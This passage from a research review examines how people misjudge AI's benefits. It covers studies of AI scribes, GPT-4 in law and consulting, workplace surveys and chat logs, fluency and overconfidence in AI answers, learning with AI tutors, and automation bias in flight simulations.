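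A much larger study compared more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,770 at the same five institutions who did not. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. But Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports no significant difference between the two groups in use of the record system outside working hours. Clinicians may therefore overestimate how much evening time a scribe saves them. However, the two studies covered different people, and only 32% of adopters in the larger one used a scribe for more than half their visits. Those who did had three times the reduction in documentation time.

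Some clinicians judged the direction of the effect correctly. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, users of DAX Copilot said they worked more efficiently, and the record system showed that they spent less time in notes and closed more appointments on the same day. Their individual estimates of the time saved were fairly modest. One put it at 15 minutes a day, another at about two hours a week, and a third found the tool "far less time-saving" than expected. The study did not check each clinician's estimate against that clinician's own log, so it does not show whether they judged the size of the saving correctly.

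The benefit users report also depends on how much of the job they are asked about. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* used simulated primary care visits. Documentation took up 36.3% of a visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. The time spent on it fell by 69.1%, but the whole visit did not become significantly shorter. A doctor thinking only of the note would truthfully report a large saving, even though a clinic manager looking at the appointment book might see none.

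### Law and consulting

Researchers can test the quality of legal work as well as its speed, because an examiner can grade a document without knowing whether its writer had an AI. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had law students do realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a contract, and graded the work blind. They decided at random who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly, and not on every task. The students said they were more satisfied when working with AI, and they correctly identified the tasks on which it had helped most.

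Like METR's developers, the students could therefore tell where AI helped more and where it helped less. For a law firm deciding which jobs to give to an AI, that ranking may be more useful than an accurate estimate of the total benefit. But the students' satisfaction would be a poor guide to quality, because they liked working with GPT-4 even though their grades barely changed.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business problem chosen to lie beyond its abilities, consultants who had it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. These results describe the consultants' output, not their own estimates of it, but they show why a single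 rating of how much AI helps can mislead. The same consultant could gain on one assignment and lose on the next, and an average rating would hide both.

### Office work and the payroll

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) write that workers have taken up chatbots faster than any earlier technology and that experiments show large productivity gains, but that effects on the labour market are much harder to find. Their research links surveys of Danish workers to official records of employment and pay. The first results, published in 2025, covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially open to AI, such as software development, teaching and journalism. Users reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time on average. The records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

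Payroll records can't show that the workers imagined their savings. Three percent of a 37-hour week is a little over an hour. If workers had gone home an hour earlier and their employers had recorded it, hours would have fallen by more than is consistent with the data. But a worker who spends the hour on another task has the same recorded hours and salary as before, so the records can rule out shorter paid weeks and higher pay, but not faster work on the original tasks.

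The 3% figure also does not look inflated next to the experiments. If a worker uses AI for a tenth of the week, and it cuts the time for that work by 30%, they save 3% of the week. The small saving reported in a survey and the larger one measured in a trial can both be right, because the trial covers only tasks where people use the AI.

Some evidence suggests that the time workers save with AI goes into more work, so they could save time on every task and still not have a shorter day. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers. Among workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said their employer had come to expect more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. Fortune's *AI isn't reducing workloads, it's straining employees* (2026) describes a study from the University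 of California, Berkeley, in which employees took on a wider range of tasks and spent their natural breaks writing more prompts.

In Lazer and colleagues' survey, a third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours reported saved. Nobody timed these workers, so the national total depends heavily on how well this 9% can estimate their savings. If they actually saved half what they reported, the total would fall by more than a quarter, even if everyone else's estimates were exactly right.

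### What chat logs miss

Logs of what people type to a chatbot don't depend on memory, but they can be unreliable too. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared a survey with such logs and found large disagreements, many of which came from the logs. They compared which tasks people use AI for, not how much it helps.

The survey covered about 5,000 Americans in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which of these they did and which they used AI for. Bick and colleagues sorted the answers into 332 work activities and calculated each activity's share of AI use. They did the same with published data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A correlation of 1 would mean that the patterns in two sources matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

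| Sources compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI logs | 0.11 |
| Survey and Anthropic logs | 0.34 |
| Survey and Microsoft logs | 0.10 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic logs | 0.38 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft logs | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft logs | 0.08 |

Anthropic's and Microsoft's logs matched each other even less closely than either matched the survey. So the survey can't be the only source of error, and no single set of logs is reliable enough to judge the survey against.

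Part of the trouble is that logs count chats, while the survey counts people. Bick and colleagues write the share of chats about task t as

c_t = ω_t · a_t · n_t / C,

where ω_t is the task's share of all work, a_t is the proportion of workers doing it who use AI for it, n_t reflects how many chats it takes to get help with it, and C scales the result so that the shares add up to one. Suppose two tasks are equally common and equally likely to involve AI, but one takes ten messages and the other takes one. The first will have ten times the share in a log that counts messages, though just as many people get help with the second.

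Logs also leave out the purpose of a request. A lawyer who asks for help polishing a brief is drafting a legal document, but a program that classifies the chat from its text alone may label it as editing. In OpenAI's data, 15.1% of chats fell under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official description includes that activity. A few such catch-all categories caused most of the disagreement between the survey and the logs. When Bick and colleagues compared the activities' ranks instead of their exact shares, the survey's correlations with the logs rose to between 0.35 and 0.57.

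The survey asked only about each worker's ten main tasks, and the OpenAI and Anthropic data left out accounts provided by employers, whose users may well do different work. When a survey and a log disagree, the first thing to check is whether they measured the same activity among the same people. The same check applies in hospitals, where a record of minutes spent on notes does not measure how tiring the work was.

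### Misjudging and misreporting

Workers may also know perfectly well how much AI helps and tell their employer something else. Let R be the saving a worker reports, B the saving they believe in and M the measured saving. Then

R − M = (R − B) + (B − M).

Suppose a worker tells her manager that AI saves her five hours a week, though she privately believes it saves three and careful timing would show one. Her report is four hours too high. Two of those hours are misreporting, because she claims more than she believes. The other two are the perception gap, an honest mistake about how much time she saves.

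In November 2026, *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them, even when it slowed them down. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reported a related kind of exaggeration. In a survey of 1,000 American workers by Visier, a company that sells workforce analytics, 48% admitted to exaggerating their AI usage or expertise to colleagues or leaders. Visier's head of research said this was more likely where employers required AI use or workers felt judged on how they used it.

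The 48% figure shows that workers have an incentive to exaggerate how often they use AI and that many do, but it does not measure how many overstate the time AI saves them. Surveys run by outsiders may get more honest answers, since these workers admitted to an outside pollster what they had hidden at work. METR's developers were answering researchers rather than an employer, so they had less reason to flatter anyone, and deliberate overstatement is a poor explanation for their perception gap.

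The Visier figure may not be stable either. A survey published only a month earlier by the software company WalkMe found that employees had largely stopped faking AI expertise (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI*). WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, suggested that they had instead become overconfident. If Adika is right, employees have gone from misreporting their expertise to misjudging it, and the numbers that reach management would look much the same.

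Some workers also hide AI's help. In a survey described in Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026), 39% of workers said they had submitted AI-assisted work without disclosing it, and 30% said they had let others praise them for work that AI had mostly done. Their managers would underestimate the benefit of AI because they would credit the employee with the AI's work. The same workforce could still overstate AI's help when managers ask about it.

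### Managers and workers

Managers generally report more benefit than the people they manage. Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026) found that leaders rate AI as far more successful than their workers do, and that the gap is almost twice as large in big organisations. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reported that most ordinary workers do not share that experience. Lazer and colleagues also found that reported savings rose steeply with seniority. Both groups could be right about their own days, since senior people may have more of the reading and writing that AI does well, but managers would be wrong to assume that everyone else's day has changed in the same way.

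Executives are less enthusiastic when asked about their own company. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) takes its headline figure from a study by the Atlanta Federal Reserve. Yet *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, based on a survey of nearly 750 executives, finds positive gains in labour productivity that vary across sectors. Both results can be true if a minority of companies gain a lot. If one company in ten became 20% more productive and the rest stayed the same, the average gain would be 2%, and 90% of executives would correctly report no gain.

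In the Fortune article, the business researcher Mark Ma also describes how he and his colleagues compared millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor with the finances and AI announcements of American public companies. Productivity was strongly associated with employees' attitudes towards AI, but had no measurable link to management's optimism about it. This may be because workers can see better than managers whether a tool helps. Ma instead suggests that fear of layoffs turns employees against AI, which then lowers productivity. People at successful companies may also be more positive about everything, including AI, so the correlation is weak evidence that workers judge AI better than managers do.

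The last column of the table rates how well each study tests people's judgement, not how well it shows that AI helps.

| Domain | Perceived benefit | Measured benefit | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: DAX Copilot, randomised trial | Task load down 39.9 points out of 400 | No significant change in time on notes | Strong evidence that relief is a poor guide to minutes; no test of time estimates |
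| Medicine: Nabla, same trial | Task load down 31.7 points | 9.5% less time on notes | As above |
| Medicine: multistate randomised trial | Less exhaustion | 0.36 fewer hours of documentation a day | Moderate; the two improved together |
| Medicine: clinicians' comments on DAX Copilot | More efficient; some put the saving at 15 minutes a day or two hours a week | Less time in notes, more same-day closures | Weak to moderate; right about direction, size untested |
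| Law: students with GPT-4 | More satisfied; picked out the tasks where AI helped most | Much faster; quality slightly and unevenly better | Moderate; accurate ranking of tasks, but students only |
| Office work: Denmark | About 3% of working time saved | No detectable change in paid hours or earnings | Weak; payroll records do not measure time per task |
| Office work: United States | A third of workers save an hour or more a week | None | None; self-report only |
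| Managers unaware of AI use | Credit goes to the employee | 39% of workers have submitted AI-assisted work without saying so | Weak; suggests that some managers underestimate AI's help |
| Managers of public companies | Optimism about AI | No measurable link to company productivity | Weak; correlation only |

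## Why fluent answers and easy work make people overrate their results

Doctors felt less burdened when they used an AI scribe, though it saved them no time, and law students enjoyed working with GPT-4, though their grades barely changed. Both groups were right about how the work felt. People go wrong when they use that feeling to judge something else, such as whether an answer is correct or how much they have learned.

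People overrate their results because they cannot observe their own accuracy. Being wrong usually feels like being right, since anyone who noticed the error would correct it. So people rely on how easily an answer reads, how quickly it came, whether it is coherent, and how hard they had to work. Psychologists call the ease of understanding something or working it out *processing fluency*. In the experiments on short chatbot tasks, users seemed to mistake low effort for speed, and people can mistake it for accuracy in much the same way.

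A reader who can't check a claim from memory may attribute the ease of reading it to the claim itself, even if that ease comes from clear print, skilled writing or having heard the claim before. In her experience, clear and familiar claims are mostly true, so she leans towards believing this one. Because she had no difficulty reading it, she also has no prompt to look it up. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent AI answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally make people check, especially novices. The review's aim was to collect harms, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

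### Ease of reading as a cue to truth

*Processing of veracity cues* describes a classic 1999 experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements on a white background, some in easy-to-read black ink and others in hard-to-read yellow. Participants judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often, whether or not they were true. Ink colour has nothing to do with whether a statement is true, so the extra belief could only have come from the ease of reading.

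Repetition has a similar effect. People rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, and researchers have replicated this many times since 1977, according to *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*. The paper's title suggests that repetition can also make information seem more fake, so ease does not always make people think better of what they read.

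The effect of repetition is much better supported than the effects of pictures and fonts. An experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* added pictures that offered no evidence but presumably made the statements easier to take in. The pictures did not change how true people thought the statements were, though whether the source was an expert, a layperson or unknown did. The better-known claim that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully has also held up poorly. Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 experiments in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) and found no such benefit. It would be rash to assume that every smooth sentence from a chatbot is more readily believed, or that a harder-to-read font would make its users more careful.

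*Truth feels easy* reports five experiments, with 712 participants in all, on where the link between ease of reading and truth comes from. People found true statements easier to read than false ones only when they already knew which were true. Ease of reading therefore reflects what a reader already believes. This makes it least useful as a sign of truth for the questions people are most likely to ask an AI, the ones they cannot answer themselves.

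### When right and wrong answers read equally well

Suppose someone drives 60 kilometres at 60 km/h, returns the same way at 30 km/h, and asks two chatbots for the average speed. One answers 45 km/h, because both legs cover the same distance and 45 is midway between 60 and 30. The other answers 40 km/h, because the whole trip covers 120 kilometres and takes three hours. Both answers are short and clear, and both include a reason. The first is wrong, because the driver spends twice as long at the slower speed, but a reader couldn't tell that from the writing. A person who had guessed 45 might well have written "45, I think", which would have been a useful warning.

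Trusting fluent statements is often sensible. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) use Bayes' theorem to conclude that fluency is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person has come across are true. Familiar statements are easy to process, and if most of what people hear is true, most familiar statements are true.

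The same theorem shows what happens to the quality of writing as a cue. In terms of odds,

P(right | smooth) / P(wrong | smooth) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(smooth | right) / P(smooth | wrong)].

The last fraction measures how strongly smooth writing indicates that an answer is correct. A colleague who gets 70 questions in 100 right might write smoothly in 80% of her right answers but only 40% of her wrong ones, because half-knowledge tends to produce hedges and gaps. The fraction is then 2, so smoothness raises the odds that an answer is right from 7:3 to 14:3, a probability of 82%. Her hesitant answers are right only 44% of the time. Someone who rechecked only the 32 hesitant answers would find 18 of her 30 errors.

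If an AI that is also right 70% of the time replaces her but writes every answer smoothly, the last fraction falls to 1, and a smooth answer is right only 70% of the time. A reader who still trusts smooth answers as much as he trusted hers will expect 82% of them to be right, overrating the AI by 12 points. He will also have no hesitant answers to recheck. If he rechecked 32 answers at random, he would find, on average, fewer than ten of the 30 errors in 100 answers.

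A more accurate model removes the overestimate. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a reader who believes it is right 82% of the time is too pessimistic. But the errors are still hard to find, because the five wrong answers in every hundred look like the correct ones.

### Feeling that one understands

Fluent explanations can also mislead people about their own understanding. The *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in a series of experiments in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. The researchers first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step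 causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of how something works higher before they tried to explain it than afterwards. This illusion of understanding was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. People who don't know a country's capital find out as soon as they try to name it, but they may use a zipper every day without noticing that they don't know how it works.

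*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that this happens partly because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. A person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to pair it with a phone, not learn about short-range radio waves. The analyst who had an AI merge two customer lists could run the script and say what it was for, and she thought she could write another one like it. If she had tried to explain line by line how the script matched names, she might have realized right away that she didn't know, and perhaps also noticed the missing customers.

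*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that AI could make this illusion worse, because people may mistake what they can easily get from a search engine or a chatbot for their own knowledge. They would overrate their understanding further if they took a shallow explanation for a deep one. This is a plausible prediction from earlier research, not a measured effect of chatbots.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

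In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell from an AI's explanation when its answer is right. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answer to each question and its explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to history, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

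The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which users normally don't see. They measured discrimination with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1.

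| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had fairly good information about which of their answers to doubt, but very little of it reached the people reading their explanations.

People were also overconfident in the multiple-choice answers. Steyvers and colleagues grouped similar estimates, compared each group's average estimate with the actual accuracy, and averaged the differences. With GPT-3.5, people's estimates were off by about 29 percentage points, whether or not they thought they knew the subject well. The error is probably smaller in everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, so the models were right only 50% to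 63% of the time. Anyone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have overestimated it here. People's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is more worrying, because more realistic expectations of average accuracy would not help them find the wrong answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how certain the explanations sounded and how long they were. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference well within the range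 of chance.

It is reasonable to trust an answer more when it comes with reasons you can check, but the participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check them. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answer after seeing the model's. When the two differed, participants were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A physicist reading an explanation of a collision between two carts might do much better, but for other readers, length was one of the few things they could judge. People who rate AI output also tend to prefer longer answers, which matters when models are trained on those ratings.

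People were less confident in answers that opened with "I am not sure" than in those that opened with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. Developers can therefore make an AI's wording a useful guide to its accuracy. The participants still did not answer more questions correctly themselves, since knowing that an answer is doubtful did not tell them the right one.

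An AI's confidence can also affect people's confidence in themselves. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it. Explanations do not reliably counteract this. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), where people who overrated themselves tended to reject good advice, explanations of the AI's reasoning did not help participants judge their own competence. Koch also cites research by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations did help, by showing where the model's reasoning differed from the user's, which gave the user a specific point to think about.

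### Estimated and actual scores

The 2022 study *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* first drew wide attention to overconfidence in AI-assisted work. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, and some of them had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to believe their code was secure. In another trial from the same year, *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues found that an assistant added few serious security bugs, if any, to code written by student programmers, so the harm to the code may have depended on the task. Codex is far weaker than current models, so neither trial is strong evidence of how secure AI-assisted code is today.

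Neither trial asked users for an estimate in the same unit as the result, but Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) did so in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. In their first study, 246 people worked through 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open beside the questions and had to send it at least one message per problem. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had got right.

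The second study had 452 participants and added a group who worked without AI. To encourage careful answers, the researchers also told everyone that accurate estimates would earn a bonus.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

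The second study gives no sign that AI made people overestimate their results more, since people thought they had done much better than they had whether or not they used it. The first study had suggested that AI did increase the overestimate, but it compared AI users with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems unaided in an older experiment by other researchers. The second study's comparison is fairer because both of its groups took part under the same conditions.

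Overrating one's results is also different from overrating the AI's help. In the first study, participants estimated that they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, so they believed it had gained them 4.9. Their actual scores were about 3.5 points above the average in the older experiment. On that rough comparison, they overestimated the AI's help by only about 1.4 points, much less than they overestimated their scores, because they also overrated what they could do alone. In the second study, the group with AI scored 3.6 points higher than the group without it, and its average estimate was 3.5 points higher. These users were far too optimistic about their scores, but not because they exaggerated what the AI added.

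Participants' confidence in single answers, which they rated from 0 to 100, was as poor a guide to whether an answer was right with AI as without it. In the second study, the AUC of these ratings was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. But the ratings were higher with AI, so much so that wrong answers given with AI received an average confidence of 82.6, compared with 77.6 for right answers given without it. A supervisor who had learned from unaided work to accept any answer its author was at least 80% sure of would let through many more errors once people started using AI, unless the supervisor raised that threshold.

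The way participants used ChatGPT may explain why they could not judge their results more accurately. About three-quarters of the 11,944 messages in the first study were little more than the question pasted in, and 59% of participants described relying heavily on the AI without examining its answers. Someone who pastes in a question and copies out the reply learns almost nothing about whether the reply is right.

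Participants who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Because participants rated their own knowledge, the link may just mean that people who think highly of their grasp of AI also think highly of their test scores. The result is weak evidence that technical knowledge causes overconfidence, but it gives no reason to expect that such knowledge would cure it.

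### Low scorers and regression to the mean

In public discussion of AI and overconfidence, people often bring up the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, in which those who do worst at a task overrate themselves most. In Kruger and Dunning's original 1999 work, people who scored in the bottom quarter placed themselves on average at the 62nd percentile (cited in Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026, *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*). The usual explanation is that people who lack a skill also lack the means to recognize this.

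Chance alone produces part of the pattern. Suppose everyone taking a 20-question test is equally able, can expect to get 10 right, and estimates 12. Luck spreads the actual scores. The unluckiest quarter average 7 and so appear to overrate themselves by 5 points, while the luckiest quarter average 13 and appear to underrate themselves by 1, even though nobody is a better judge than anyone else. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*: a group selected for its extreme scores will tend to look less extreme on any other measure, including its own estimates. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* accepts that regression explains some of the Dunning–Kruger effect and notes that researchers still dispute how much.

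Fernandes and colleagues tried to separate a real Dunning–Kruger effect from this artefact. In their model, a person's score depends on hidden skill θ and luck, while the person's estimate depends on (θ + b)/σ. A bias b above zero raises everyone's estimate. Noise σ above 1 brings the estimates of weak and strong participants closer together than their skills are. The effect is real only if b is above zero and σ is above 1.

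Without AI, σ was 1.78 in the older sample and 1.53 in the second study, so the effect was present. With AI, it was 1.01 and 1.13, neither of which differs clearly from 1. On this analysis, AI users overrated themselves regardless of skill. A simple chart would have given a different impression, because in the first study the lowest-scoring group of AI users overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, which looks like the familiar pattern.

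The effect may have disappeared because AI users' scores were so similar, rather than because weak performers became better judges. ChatGPT working alone averaged 13.65 on the problems. In the first study, 55% of the AI users scored 14 to 16, and none scored higher. With so many people near the AI's own score, there were few differences in skill for their estimates to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues raise the possibility that AI made people about equally skilled but left them unaware of how well they did.

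High scorers in these experiments also overrated their AI-assisted answers. This weakens the common argument for having an organisation's strongest staff check an AI's work, which depends on only weak performers overrating their answers.

### Learning that feels like more than it is

Smooth writing doesn't indicate whether an AI's answer is true. In learning, ease can even be a bad sign, because easy practice may mean the learner is doing less of the work that builds a skill.

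Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned university physics students to hear a polished lecture or to work through the same material actively in class. The active group scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less. Students mistook the ease of following a good lecture for learning, and the struggle of solving problems for a failure to learn.

According to *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations*, people can usually assume that what they process easily now will be easy to remember later, and they use this assumption to choose what to study. A student who finds one chapter easy and another hard is generally right to spend the evening on the hard one. The assumption fails when the ease comes from a teacher's skill or an AI rather than from the student's own knowledge.

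Bastani and colleagues tested this with 994 high-school students, who practised mathematics over a school term. Some had a version of GPT-4 that answered freely, some had a tutor version that gave hints and held back solutions, and others had no AI. Koch reports that during practice, students with the unrestricted version scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher, but that in a later exam without AI, the unrestricted group scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The tutor largely prevented that loss but, as *Designing Against Deskilling* points out, did not produce better exam results than practising without AI.

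Students who had used the unrestricted version did not recognise that they had fallen behind, and their practice scores would have given them no reason to suspect it. Practice scores would have misled the tutor group as well, since that group's scores more than doubled in practice but the group had no advantage in the exam.

*Designing Against Deskilling* reports a newer experiment, from August 2026, with a less alarming result. In it, 704 adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone. Those who practised with an AI assistant got 77% of the practice problems right, compared with 68% for those without one. On the test, the AI group got 62% right and the others 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the study was too small to rule out a real loss. After practising with AI, the odds of a correct answer could have been anywhere from 58% lower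 to 51% higher.

The assistant in this experiment gave a full solution only when someone explicitly asked, and fewer than 40% of participants with unrestricted access ever did. In an earlier fraction experiment, which found weaker performance after AI-assisted practice, 61% of participants said they used the assistant mainly to get answers. The participants who asked for more complete answers in the 2026 experiment also did worse on the test. They may have been weaker at fractions to begin with, though the analysis adjusted for how confident they felt about doing the task alone.

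Before the test, participants predicted how many of the six questions they would get right. The accuracy of these predictions did not differ significantly between people who had practised with AI and people who had not, so using AI does not always give learners a false idea of what they can do. However, these participants saw the correct solution after every practice problem, and the researchers had told them that they would take the test alone, which would both have helped them predict realistically. A student who gets homework done with a chatbot may not see correct solutions or be told to expect a test without AI.

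*Designing Against Deskilling* reviews other recent trials, which have mixed results. AI tutors that follow good teaching practice can outperform active learning in class. In a meta-analysis of programming studies, AI raised productivity while people had it but had no significant effect on what they learned. Understanding tends to be weaker when people use AI to produce solutions and better when they ask it for explanations. These findings suggest that how learners use AI matters more than whether they have it.

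Kobler and colleagues looked at ten recent papers that tested AI tutors on real students and found that nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of how much they had learned. If easy help pleases students but spares them the practice they need, tutors that teach less will score higher on these measures.

### Output, understanding and self-assessment

Koch proposes *AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling* to replace the popular idea that AI simply strengthens the Dunning–Kruger effect. On this account, AI weakens the links between people's skill, the quality of their work, and their opinion of themselves. Koch defines decoupling by three conditions: with AI, output rises much more than understanding, self-assessment rises about as much as output, and calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

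There is good evidence that output rises more than understanding. The students in Bastani's study did better in practice but worse or no better in the exam, and the fraction learners' gain in practice was gone by the test.

In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, estimates were 3.5 points higher and scores 3.6 points higher, which almost exactly fits the claim that self-assessment follows output. But those estimates were rightly about how people had done *with* AI, whereas Koch's argument depends on people mistaking the AI's performance for their own ability. Participants in the first study largely avoided this mistake. They estimated 16.5 correct answers with AI and 11.6 without it, so they knew that much of their score came from the AI. The school trial, where students failed to notice how little they had learned, fits Koch's account better.

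Calibration did not clearly get worse with AI. In the second study, the gap between people's estimates and their scores was the same size with and without AI, and the fraction learners' predictions were no less accurate after using AI. Koch writes that the gap widens with AI, but an unchanged gap also satisfies Koch's definition, which only requires that calibration not improve.

Koch expects the problem to be smaller when people have an independent sign of how well they are doing, such as real expertise or outside feedback. The results for the fraction learners, who saw the correct solution each time, fit this expectation. Feeling knowledgeable is evidently not enough. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who thought they knew a subject were no better at spotting the AI's errors in it. None of these experiments tested acknowledged experts working in their own field, who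 are the people institutions most often ask to approve an AI's work.

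## Automation bias: how reviewers miss AI errors

In studies, even experts such as pilots and radiologists often fail to notice when an automated system gives them wrong information. They make two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a system's wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system gave no warning. Suppose a pharmacist uses software that flags dangerous combinations of drugs. If it flags a harmless pair and she withholds a medicine the patient needs, she makes a commission error. If it doesn't flag a dangerous pair and she hands over both, she makes an omission error.

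A chatbot can cause both errors with one answer. Its summary of a contract may misstate the notice period and leave out a penalty clause. A lawyer reading the summary can check the notice period because it is mentioned, but nothing there would prompt her to look for a penalty clause.

### Complacency, justified trust and self-assessment

*Complacency* means monitoring a system too little, whereas automation bias shows up in what people decide. A guard who has stopped watching the alarm panel is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They argue that automation bias also depends partly on attention, so the two overlap. But someone can also look at the contradicting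 evidence and still side with the machine, and telling that person to look more carefully would not help.

Following a system that turns out to be wrong is a sign of bias when people have better evidence available and give that evidence too little weight. But if a tool is right 99 times in 100 and checking takes an hour, a person who accepts its answer to a trivial question has made a reasonable choice, even if that answer is wrong.

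Automation bias is also different from misjudging how much an AI helps. METR found that developers overestimated their time savings, but this does not show that they missed errors in the code.

### The founding experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did much of the early work on automation bias in the 1990s, using simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

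Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The aid still improved their overall results:

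| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which it was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is the total minus the other rows.) The students gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it failed, a net gain of about five. But the aid alone was right on 88 events, and the students who supervised it scored 88.7, so their checking added almost nothing. If they had handled the 12 faulty events as well as the unaided students did, they would have scored about 95.

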